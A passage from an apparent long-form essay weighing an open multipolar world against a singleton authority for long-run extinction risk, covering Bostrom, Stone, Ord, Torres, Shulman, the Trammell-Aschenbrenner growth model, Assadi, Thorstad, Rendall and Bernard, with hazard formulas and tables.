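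The hypothesis is also about something less severe than extinction. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. A world could recover from many such events. Even in the pessimistic version of easy nukes, society collapses only to the point where nobody can assemble a bomb, and some people survive. They or their descendants might rediscover the weapon, so the devastation could recur many times without anyone causing extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but he does not argue for it separately. The singleton argument's first premise requires an even stricter version, in which the result is extinction.

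Not every vulnerability would require a permanent authority. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end, for example when people develop an affordable defence. The world becomes permanently vulnerable only if no defence is possible and people never forget how to make the weapon.

The powers he asks for are also narrow. The global institution would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races and control the most dangerous technologies. The argument does not require it to make states cooperate on most other matters or to fix people's values. However, the argument does not require the institution to be legitimate either. Under this argument, a single superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency.

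Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball is in sight and creating the authority then would work. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and agreed to only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but a blog post explaining how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon could spread in hours. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that the system should be permanent.

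### The number of actors

A divided world could also be dangerous without a black ball, because it contains many actors. Bostrom notes that if each actor has an independent chance of taking a given action alone, the probability that at least one takes it approaches certainty as the number of actors grows.

Suppose there are N independent actors and each has a probability e of causing humanity's extinction in a given century. The probability that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − e, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − e)^N. The hazard is therefore:

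h = 1 − (1 − e)^N

When N × e is small, this is close to N × e. The table shows the hazard if each actor's risk is one in a billion per century.

| Independent actors | Hazard per century | Expected full centuries survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | about a billion |
| 1 million | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1% | about 100 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | about 10 |
| 1 billion | 63% | less than 1 |

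A civilization with 100 million independent star systems would face a risk of about 9.5% per century even if each system's own risk were only one in a billion. To lower the total to 1%, each system would have to reduce its risk to one in ten billion.

An expanding civilization has a harder task because the number of settled systems, N, keeps growing. If settlers spread at a steady speed through evenly scattered stars, N grows with the cube of time. When N is fixed, the total risk stays finite if each system's risk falls like 1/t², but during this expansion each system's risk must fall faster than 1/t⁴. Once the settlers run out of new stars, N stops growing and the easier condition applies again.

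A singleton that could control everyone able to cause extinction would in effect reduce N in the formula to one. But that one actor's e might be much higher than one in a billion. If the risk without a singleton is 9.5% per century, creating one improves the chance of survival only if its own risk is lower.

### Settling other stars

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that space settlement would increase the risk of extinction, although people often propose it as a protection. Some catastrophes could spread from one star system to all the others, so each new settlement would be another place where one could start. Stone considers such a catastrophe practically certain across hundreds of millions of systems and billions of years, if it is physically possible and no effective common government prevents it.

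Stone lists ten threats and guesses how likely each is to be possible and how likely it would be to destroy a galactic civilization if it happened.

| Threat | Possible | Would destroy a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
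| Collapse of society, or loss of what makes it valuable | 10% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with another universe | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

The self-replicating machines would be probes that copy themselves, travel between stars and attack any civilization they find. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough event might cause vacuum decay, creating a bubble of more stable vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

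If these probabilities are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one threat is both possible and capable of destroying the whole civilization. But most of that comes from machines, superintelligence and aliens, which a civilization might be able to defend against. The six threats from exotic physics have a combined probability of 71%. Stone says that 1% would be a more conservative figure for the speculative physics. Using 1% for each of the six except vacuum decay, the combined probability is about 52%, nearly all of it from vacuum decay.

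The estimate for vacuum decay is therefore crucial, and Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, challenged it in a comment on the post. Stone based the 50% on a survey of opinion about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. Respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered that physics can describe a black hole weighing 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. This is a good counterexample to Stone's general principle, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

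Stone later estimated a 20% to 70% probability that galaxy-ending threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilization. Even at 70%, there is a 30% chance that they would never endanger an open world. Because long-run survival depends on the safest possibility that has a real chance of being true, Stone's argument would leave an open world a substantial chance of lasting, unless something else destroyed it.

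For a government to prevent these threats, Stone thinks it would have to meet six requirements:

1. It spreads ahead of human civilization, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-ending catastrophe or to astronomical amounts of suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from going through with it.
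6. It can identify emerging alien civilizations and either absorb them or work with them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God". Humanity might have to create a superintelligence that meets them before settling other stars, and Stone would ban interstellar travel until humanity solves the problem.

Such demanding requirements make an open galaxy look hopeless, but they are also a problem for defenders of a singleton, because they suggest that any real authority would fall short and leave some hazard behind. Signals between stars take years, so Stone expects that governing a galaxy would require many superintelligences acting independently but in coordination. Unless they were extremely alike, the formula for many actors would apply to them too.

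Several readers thought the danger was real but manageable. One suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. A commenter on LessWrong argued that humanity would almost certainly create a superintelligence before it became an interstellar civilization, and that the superintelligence would then govern everything within reach. Stone answered that the important moment is the first mission that makes further expansion inevitable, and that this might come earlier, although later, faster ships could probably catch up with it. These readers deny that settlement would doom humanity, but like Stone, they rely on common enforcement to prevent disaster. Finnveden thought things might go well even without coordination, because defence may be easier than attack in space.

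### How many settlements are safest

Settlements can also serve as backup copies of civilization, as described earlier. Ord, commenting on Stone's post, combines this benefit with the added risk in a simple model. In each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization everywhere. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the others. With n planets, the hazard is approximately:

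h ≈ 0.1^n + n × 0.000001

The first term is the chance that every planet fails separately in the same century, and the second is the chance that one of them destroys all the rest.

| Planets | Hazard per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Under Ord's figures, which he chose arbitrarily, six planets are the safest number. Ten thousand are about as dangerous as two, and a million are far more dangerous than one. A smaller risk of universal destruction would make the safest number larger. But the general pattern, that extra planets soon stop adding much protection while the risk they create keeps growing, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

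Ord thinks it might not be hard to reduce the risk to 1% per century within a few centuries. But with 100 billion settlements, each would have to lower its own chance of destroying everyone to about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk at 1%, and he is less sure that this is possible.

He thinks population affects the risk differently from the number of star systems. A well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but nobody can restrain the most reckless system in a galaxy without a common government. This supports the singleton because it implies that good government can keep the risk from rising with population. But it also means that N should count independent governments rather than individuals, so an open world with a few well-run powers could be fairly safe.

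Ord now points out that even if all settlements cooperated and had good aims, each could still cause a disaster by accident. He had long favoured a common constitution that would forbid settlements to attack each other or prepare advanced weapons. Because of the risk of accidents, a singleton would have to limit what settlements can do, as well as stop them from fighting. Ord suggests that most settlements could have no inhabitants, or people living happily with simple technology or in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside. Alternatively, humanity could identify every possible universal catastrophe in advance and build several layers of protection against each.

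### War between settlements

So far the danger has come from accidents and a few reckless actors. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) argues that colonizing the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Torres gives war as the main reason in an academic article from the same year. The argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in a state of war. Even those who want peace have reason to fear their neighbours, and this fear can lead them to attack first.

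According to Torres, settlers would evolve into many species with their own cultures, politics and religions. These species would have little basis for trust and would live in constant fear of one another when they were not fighting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the article, quotes Torres's conclusion that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable". Torres agrees with the singleton's defenders about what happens when power is divided, but recommends staying on Earth as the remedy.

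Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that this projects human aggression onto beings who may not have it. Natural selection produced aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives, and a society of digital minds that can copy themselves easily would no longer be subject to the same pressures. Cirkovic admits that such beings could still have conflicting goals and ideologies, but argues that anyone who predicts wars between them has to show that these conflicts are enough to cause a war.

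This reply understates Hobbes's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being naturally aggressive. Two peaceful powers can end up at war if neither can be sure of the other's intentions and striking first brings a large advantage, as in Bostrom's Type 2a case. Cirkovic's better answer to that version of the argument is that an attacker would gain very little by striking across interstellar distances. If defence has such an advantage, the fear behind Hobbes's argument largely disappears.

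Cirkovic also doubts that anyone could build weapons capable of destroying a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Sun-like stars entirely into energy. This is a convincing argument against scattering stars, but an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars, and self-replicating machines or vacuum decay would need only a trigger. Cirkovic dismisses vacuum decay as pure speculation, so the disagreement on this point is about physics.

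Torres's argument is also much weaker for Mars than for the far side of the Milky Way, because communication delays grow with distance. Cirkovic notes that messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays ancient empires dealt with. Only a civilization spread across much of the galaxy would face delays of thousands of years.

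The objection with the widest consequences is that the argument also applies to Earth. If diversity leads to war, it is even more dangerous on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach. A government that accepted this would have to suppress differences between people everywhere. Cirkovic finds this repugnant and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. He adds that much of the same criticism could apply to Bostrom's singleton. A defender of the singleton can reply that it need only prevent violence and can let people differ in other ways, as liberal states try to do. This reply works only if the singleton can prevent extinction without controlling what people believe and become.

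### Whether actors choose independently

The formula for many actors assumes that each one behaves independently of the others. If 100 million star systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, the total risk could be anywhere from one in a billion to 10%, depending on how closely their choices are linked. Assuming independence gives 9.5%, which is close to the maximum.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Ord's view that hostile AI and vacuum decay are almost completely correlated across planets, because if they affect one, they will probably affect all. This correlation makes settlement more dangerous, since a disaster in one system spreads to the rest. Correlation between choices makes it less dangerous, because if all the systems would make the same decision, adding more of them doesn't add more chances for someone to make the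 wrong one.

Suppose the 100 million systems use only 1,000 different AI designs to govern themselves, and systems with the same design always act alike. There are then only 1,000 independent decision-makers, and the hazard per century falls from 9.5% to about one in a million.

The effect is even stronger if shared values also last over time. In one example, there is a 99.9% chance that all systems permanently have values that rule out any dangerous experiment. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, each system has a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing extinction. The average risk per system starts at one in a billion, as before. But humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 99.9%, while with independent systems its chance of lasting even 100 centuries would be about 1 in 22,000.

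Some accident risks are correlated because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If an experiment cannot trigger vacuum decay in one laboratory, it cannot do so in another, so running it on a million planets may be little more dangerous than running it once. Multiplying accident risk, as Ord does, makes more sense for mistakes in operating dangerous machines, or for experiments whose outcome depends partly on chance.

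In later work, Stone accounts for the possibility that civilizations' choices are correlated. Stone traces the danger to three features of the actors in space: they are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, divergent enough to act independently, and abundant. Removing any one of these would reduce the threat. Settlers could limit how many resources each civilization owns, send the same AI systems to every star, or use machines to collect resources without creating new independent powers. Stone also thinks that if advanced civilizations tend to discover the same moral truths, they may all avoid experiments that could destroy everyone, even if they agree about nothing else.

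However, most of these arrangements work only if everyone keeps to them. A limit on resources needs someone to enforce it, and Stone doubts that informal norms would hold among billions of civilizations, since a few could combine their resources and ignore the rules. Identical AI systems might share a flaw that makes them all fail together, or they might diverge after thousands of years of separate experience. Moral agreement would have to include everyone with the power to cause extinction, since a single exception could be enough to cause it.

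Universal agreement on basic values would also count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. If an open world becomes safe through such agreement, defenders of the open world and defenders of a singleton can both claim to be right. But this agreement could develop without anyone founding an authority or imposing values on others, so it is no reason to accept a singleton whose values are worse.

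## The case that an open world can become safe

Writers who expect the hazard to fall usually rely on better defences, greater wealth and enforceable treaties rather than universal moral agreement, which is a lot to hope for. An open world has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if these lower the hazard fast enough for its total over all time to be finite, while power stays divided.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

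Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks the risk of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. He gave seven reasons in a 2022 comment, which are reproduced in a wiki entry by Pablo, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor. The table lists them, and its last column adds a judgement about whether each needs a common authority.

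| Development | What it would protect against | Common authority needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases | No, if each place can protect itself |
| Advanced technology in neutral countries | Nuclear winter | No |
| Cheap local production | Collapse of long supply chains | No |
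| Settlements in space | Local disasters | No |
| AI systems that reliably share human goals | Hostile AI and many other threats | Partly |
| AI police that enforce treaties | War with weapons of mass destruction | Yes, for the weapons the treaty covers |

The first five would help people survive without anyone else's cooperation. A country with good air filters and quick disease detection is safer whatever its neighbours do. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight around the world, would kill people in neutral countries mainly by ruining harvests. A neutral country that could produce food without sunlight would probably survive it.

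Hostile AI is harder for one country to keep out. Shulman responds that a hostile system is most dangerous when it has room to multiply. He estimates that the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive today. Once trustworthy systems had filled that space, a hostile newcomer would be vastly outnumbered. Independent powers could each run their own trustworthy systems, but one power running untrustworthy systems on a large scale could still endanger everyone else.

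The treaty police come closest to a singleton. States would build the system together and inspect it, and it might then enforce a ban on such wars for billions of years. It would not collect taxes or draw borders, so it falls short of Bostrom's definition. But no state could override it on the ban, which would be locked in. Shulman's safe world is therefore open in most respects, with something like a singleton in charge of the most dangerous weapons.

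Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state this robust. He puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, roughly the chance of encountering an alien civilization, and a singleton would face that risk too. An open world with this level of risk would last 100 million years on average. If a singleton carried a 10% risk during the transition and none afterwards, it would take more than ten million years for its chance of survival to exceed the open world's.

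### Wealth and the willingness to pay for safety

Shulman's list covers how people could make the world safer, but not why they would pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If we plot the hazard against time, the total risk is the area under the curve. Faster progress takes humanity through the same levels of technology in less time, which makes the curve narrower and the area smaller. If the area is infinite, humanity is doomed no matter how fast it progresses.

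Stopping progress keeps the hazard at its current level forever, which eventually makes extinction certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that a disaster returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

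This version gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. A fuller version therefore lets society give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection:

C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much society could consume, and x is the share of that amount it does consume. C is the resulting consumption, δ is the hazard per year, and k is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so society can lower the hazard by keeping consumption steady and spending all the gains from progress on safety.

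A planner chooses x to maximize expected well-being, giving less weight to the distant future. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Past a certain point the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard can fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar pattern for pollution.

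Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| Value of γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much well-being consumption can provide. Near the ceiling, people gain almost nothing from consuming more but could still lose everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies in support of a value above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation.

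They set today's risk that humanity destroys itself at about 0.1% per year, or roughly 10% per century. The risk rises for another 25 years and then declines, which leaves humanity a 65% chance of never destroying itself. If technology suddenly jumped ahead ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk.

But with the simulation's settings, nearly all of society's capacity eventually goes into safety. The share of potential output that people consume ends up halving about every 58 years, though consumption still grows by 0.8% per year because technology improves faster than the share shrinks. Technology also has to keep improving quickly. If it grew only as a power of time, that power would have to be greater than five for humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely.

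Faster progress can also do harm if it is unbalanced. Suppose protective measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/t², while dangerous technology increases it in proportion to t^n. The total hazard over all time is finite if n is below 1 and infinite if n is above 1. Speeding up only the dangerous technology could therefore reduce humanity's chance of long-run survival from fair to zero.

Speed also matters less if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. If each invention is a separate draw from Bostrom's urn, faster progress brings the same risks forward without changing their total, unless society responds by spending more on safety. If invention were the only source of danger, stopping would be safest. But some dangerous technologies already exist, so stopping is also risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their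 paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

### One planner or many

The model assumes a single planner, which is its most important assumption for the choice between an open world and a singleton. Aschenbrenner presented an early version of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and Shulman objected that treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A single planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, because it would have had nobody to fight. But a state that fears conquest has a reason to build dangerous weapons however rich it becomes.

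To see how much divided power matters, suppose the model has 20 equal powers that each choose their own safety spending. Each is responsible for a twentieth of the hazard and cares only about its own people, so it gives safety a twentieth of the weight that a world planner would. By a rough calculation, with the other settings unchanged, they start spending on safety in about 135 years instead of 25. By then the hazard is about 1.6% per year. The chance of lasting indefinitely drops from 65% to around 2%.

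The chance of survival does not drop to zero, because even these selfish powers eventually become rich enough to make the hazard fall exponentially. So neglecting other people's safety does not by itself prove the singleton argument's first premise, that the hazard persists in an open world. But the calculation leaves out arms races, which give states a reason to increase the danger as well as to neglect it.

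Actual governments seem to be far from the model's optimal policy. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the far future. If so, governments that spend too little on prevention are failing by ordinary standards. That is discouraging evidence about how they behave, but it also means they could do much better without becoming unusually altruistic.

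*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critical review of the early model, concludes that replacing the model's simplifying assumptions with equally reasonable ones can easily overturn its results. The review accepts that better-off people care more about preserving their future relative to consuming more today, which raises the amount society ought to spend on safety. This is a good reason to expect a richer world to spend more on safety, but it doesn't show that the spending will be enough.

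### Restraint without a world government

Independent powers might still find ways to stop competition from driving them into danger. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi studies how competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. One example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory.

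Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent this sort of outcome. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. Strong multilateral coordination could let many powers enforce such bans together. And if defence were much easier than attack, each power could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Assadi is mainly concerned with the direction civilization takes if it survives, but all three conditions could also restrain arms races. Of the three, only world government requires a singleton.

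Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. But they were neighbours who could easily see who was cheating, and a single violation would not have killed them all.

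Rival states find this harder, even when they are rational, partly because they hide information. The United States might want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but an enemy could use the proof to learn how to prevent retaliation. Cryptography may eventually let states prove such facts without revealing anything else.

States also have trouble committing to future behaviour. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide a disputed territory accordingly. The stronger country may use its new land to become stronger still and then demand the rest. Assadi discusses two possible remedies. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement automatically.

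Joint construction is risky because one party might sabotage the machine. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write sabotaged software for checking nuclear disarmament. The software had to look correct to expert reviewers but accept fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The winning entry could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Stricter programming languages might have prevented that trick, but a treaty system that had to work for millions of years would be exposed to many more.

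A strong defensive advantage could keep societies safe without requiring them to trust each other. Assadi suggests that the sea once gave the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean such an advantage, and that they remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach them. The advantage disappeared when outsiders built better ships, which shows that technology can end even a very long-lasting advantage.

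Assadi estimates the chance that nothing restrains competition by multiplying the probabilities that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose there is no world government, coordination has a 40% chance of succeeding, and defence has a 40% chance of being dominant if coordination fails. The chance that neither works is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. An open world would therefore have a 64% chance of restraining competition, though it would still have to prevent accidents.

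The boundary between coordination and world government is blurry. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. A worldwide confederation with a similar structure might count as either an open world or a singleton. Whatever it was called, humanity's survival would depend on whether the confederation's members could build extinction-level weapons.

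### Defence and distance in space

Stone's argument that settling other stars would doom humanity depends on threats that settlers cannot stop. Finnveden thinks settlers could stop several of these threats. Destroying something very far away requires concentrating a lot of energy on a very small target, for example with a narrow laser beam or a fast-moving rock. If the target keeps shifting its position unpredictably, the attacker knows only where it was years ago and will probably miss. A technologically advanced civilization could also watch for hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became numerous.

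This works better for spacecraft and small habitats than for planets, which cannot dodge. Finnveden is not very confident, and says only that attack is less than 50% likely to have the advantage. Vacuum decay worries him more, because no defence would help once it had started. Prevention of threats like that would have to begin before settlers left home. Sending AI monitors with them, as proposed, could achieve this without a common government for everything else, but the monitors would be another narrow enforcement system, like Shulman's treaty police.

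Another reply to Stone is that colonies could escape disaster by moving apart at close to the speed of light. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that if probes separate at nearly twice the speed of light, no disaster could reach them all, and the risk of extinction might fall to zero permanently. But speeds do not add this way in special relativity, as a reply pointed out. If two probes leave the same place in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light, their speed relative to each other is about 94% of the speed of light, so a signal or disaster travelling at the speed of light can still get from one to the other.

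The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them, but according to the reply, this would take about 20 billion years. Until then, a colony's only protection would be its head start. If it is ten light-years ahead of a bubble of vacuum decay and travels at 90% of the speed of light, the bubble catches it after 100 years. At 99%, this takes 1,000 years. Civilization might survive in a thin shell at the edge of the expanding disaster, but only while the colonies there kept moving outward at nearly the speed of light.

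Distance protects much better against slower threats. A fast colony can permanently outrun hostile machines that travel at half its speed. So distance makes an open galaxy safer from weapons and machines, but it offers little lasting protection from vacuum decay if someone can trigger it.

### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

Shulman's forecast is a version of the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis depends on the dangerous period being short and the risk after it being very low, and that its defenders have shown neither. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. If an open world took fifty centuries to become safe, humanity's chance of surviving until then at that rate would be about 1 in 70,000.

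In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect safety soon. One, from the astronomer Carl Sagan and later Ord, is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this vague, so he considers what particular virtues might achieve. If humanity became more united, for example, each country would care about everyone's safety and not just its own people's. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make each one's reason to reduce risk at most 20 times stronger, which he considers far too little.

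In the 20-power version of the growth model, however, a twentyfold increase in the weight on safety raises the chance of lasting indefinitely from 2% to 65%. Unity may therefore matter more than Thorstad allows, although this depends on the growth model being roughly right, which he also doubts.

His objections to the Kuznets curve concern Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. There, consumption drives the risk, but people most worried about extinction usually blame new technologies such as engineered diseases and AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model withstands his criticism, and that model does make the hazard depend directly on technology.

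Thorstad also points out that safety research can create new dangers. Technology for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing it may do more harm than good. This is still a problem for the current model, in which spending the gains from progress to improve safety always reduces the total hazard. Like Shulman, Thorstad doubts that governments will choose the best policy, because each country benefits from safety that others pay for and politicians think only as far as the next election.

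Space settlement is the third reason. Thorstad agrees that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are only a small part of the danger. He doubts that a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth would fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity. If he is right about everything else, the open world stays dangerous and a singleton is the main remaining way to end the danger. His case against the time of perils then supports the first premise of the argument for a singleton, whether or not he would accept its conclusion.

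### Rendall's answers

Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replies that Thorstad's pessimism depends on treating extinction risk as constant. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. If that risk never changed, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the 100-year estimate plausible but thinks the 10,000-year estimate is far too low.

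One reason is that some dangers, such as the creation of superintelligent AI, may come only once. Others may turn out not to exist. If superintelligence is impossible, for instance, it was never a threat, and it will not become possible in a later year. Rendall also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern figure was at least ten times too high. Finally, most catastrophes would leave survivors, so even a terrible one might not cause extinction.

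Rendall also suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might permanently neutralize the other existential risks. He puts the overall chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which he calls a subjective judgement. This is a reasonable answer to Thorstad, because even a small chance of lasting safety makes the expected future very long. But it supports the open world less than it first appears to, because part of the 5% or 10% comes from the singleton, and Rendall does not say how much.

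His other arguments do apply to a world of many powers. On space, he argues that a hostile AI sent as a signal needs someone to receive it. Some settlers might leave to avoid such dangers and cut off all communication with other worlds, perhaps using their own AI to stay isolated. Even if only a few of many settlements managed this, humanity could have a long future. But a hostile AI could send killer machines instead of signals, and settlements within the solar system would be fragile and only a few years' journey away. Isolation is a much better defence if the settlers are far away or nobody has a reason to pursue them.

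Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that claims about lasting safety are implausible to begin with and have too little evidence to justify a probability of several percent. Yet he has conceded that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true would make reducing the risk today astronomically valuable. But so small a chance would not support choosing an open world over a singleton. If an open world has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting indefinitely, a singleton with a 1% chance is 10,000 times as likely to do so.

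### What the hypothesis requires

David Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities breaks down a particularly strong version of the time of perils hypothesis, in which AI both causes most of today's danger and later ends it. Bernard lists 18 premises that this version may need. Many concern the value of the future or how to judge it, such as whether animals will suffer and whether future lives should count equally. Those matter for deciding what to do, but not for whether the risk will fall. Five premises bear directly on that:

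- Trustworthy AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It can stop hostile AI systems that people build later.
- It stays trustworthy indefinitely.
- Nobody with harmful aims ever gains control of it.
- No unforeseen danger destroys humanity before people or their AI systems can prepare for it.

Bernard does not give a probability for each premise, but thinks it reasonable to have low credence in the whole version. Anyone who relied on it alone would have to be willing to act on a probability below 1%. That figure covers all 18 premises, so it counts less against the open world than it might seem to. If each of the five premises above has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

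Some of the premises also support one another. An AI system strong enough to stop every hostile rival could probably stop most criminals from taking control of it. Bernard also allows that the risk could fall in other ways, such as through settlements in space or better non-AI technology. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which ordinary defences provide most of the protection, would not need AI to remain trustworthy forever.

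The safety of a singleton run by AI would depend on nearly all the same five premises. It would have to deal with every other risk, keep its goals, resist anyone trying to take control, and prepare for unknown dangers. Doubts about these premises therefore lower the odds for both kinds of world. They count more against the open world only where many separate AI systems would be harder to keep safe than one.

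### Evidence that could settle the question

For a very long time, survival alone will provide little evidence about whether the hazard is falling. Suppose the hazard either stays at 1% per century or starts at 1% and halves each century. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years in the first case and a 98% chance in the second, so surviving that long would favour the falling hazard by odds of only about 1.08 to 1. Reaching odds of ten to one would take around 23,000 years of survival.

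Trends in particular dangers would be more informative. Shulman's forecast for biological threats would look more plausible if the cost of protecting a city from a new disease fell faster than the cost of creating such a disease, and less plausible if attackers still had the advantage after decades of work on detection and barriers. Laboratory accidents and false alarms of nuclear attack happen far more often than extinction could, so a steady fall in either might show up within decades if governments reported them honestly.

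Spending on safety can directly test the growth model. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what people sacrifice for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Their model predicts that the world will give up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety as it gets richer. If rich countries instead relaxed their safety rules whenever a rival seemed to be catching up, that would be good evidence for Shulman's criticism of the single planner.

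States could also test whether coordination is feasible before their survival depends on it. They could build treaty-monitoring systems together and pay experts to sabotage them, as the Underhanded C Contest did. If skilled saboteurs repeatedly failed, that would be better evidence that an open world can be safe than any general argument about cooperation. For interstellar settlement, the most important evidence would come from physics. Showing that vacuum decay is impossible to trigger would remove the strongest reason to think that a single careless colony could destroy all the others.

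## The case for securing survival while leaving values open

Suppose saboteurs keep defeating the best treaty-monitoring systems, and physicists find a way to trigger vacuum decay. Humanity would then have a strong reason to create an authority that could prevent extinction, but it would still have no reason to make its values permanent. The authority could end the hazard while leaving people free to decide almost everything else and to change their minds later. On this view, the argument from survival supports at most a single world authority with few duties.

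Followers of the survival-only rule would accept a singleton that leaves values open if it were as safe as one with fixed values. But if fixing the values made extinction even slightly less likely, they would have to favor fixing them. So the disagreement is partly about whether the two can be equally safe, and partly about how much a small difference in safety should count.

### An authority with few duties

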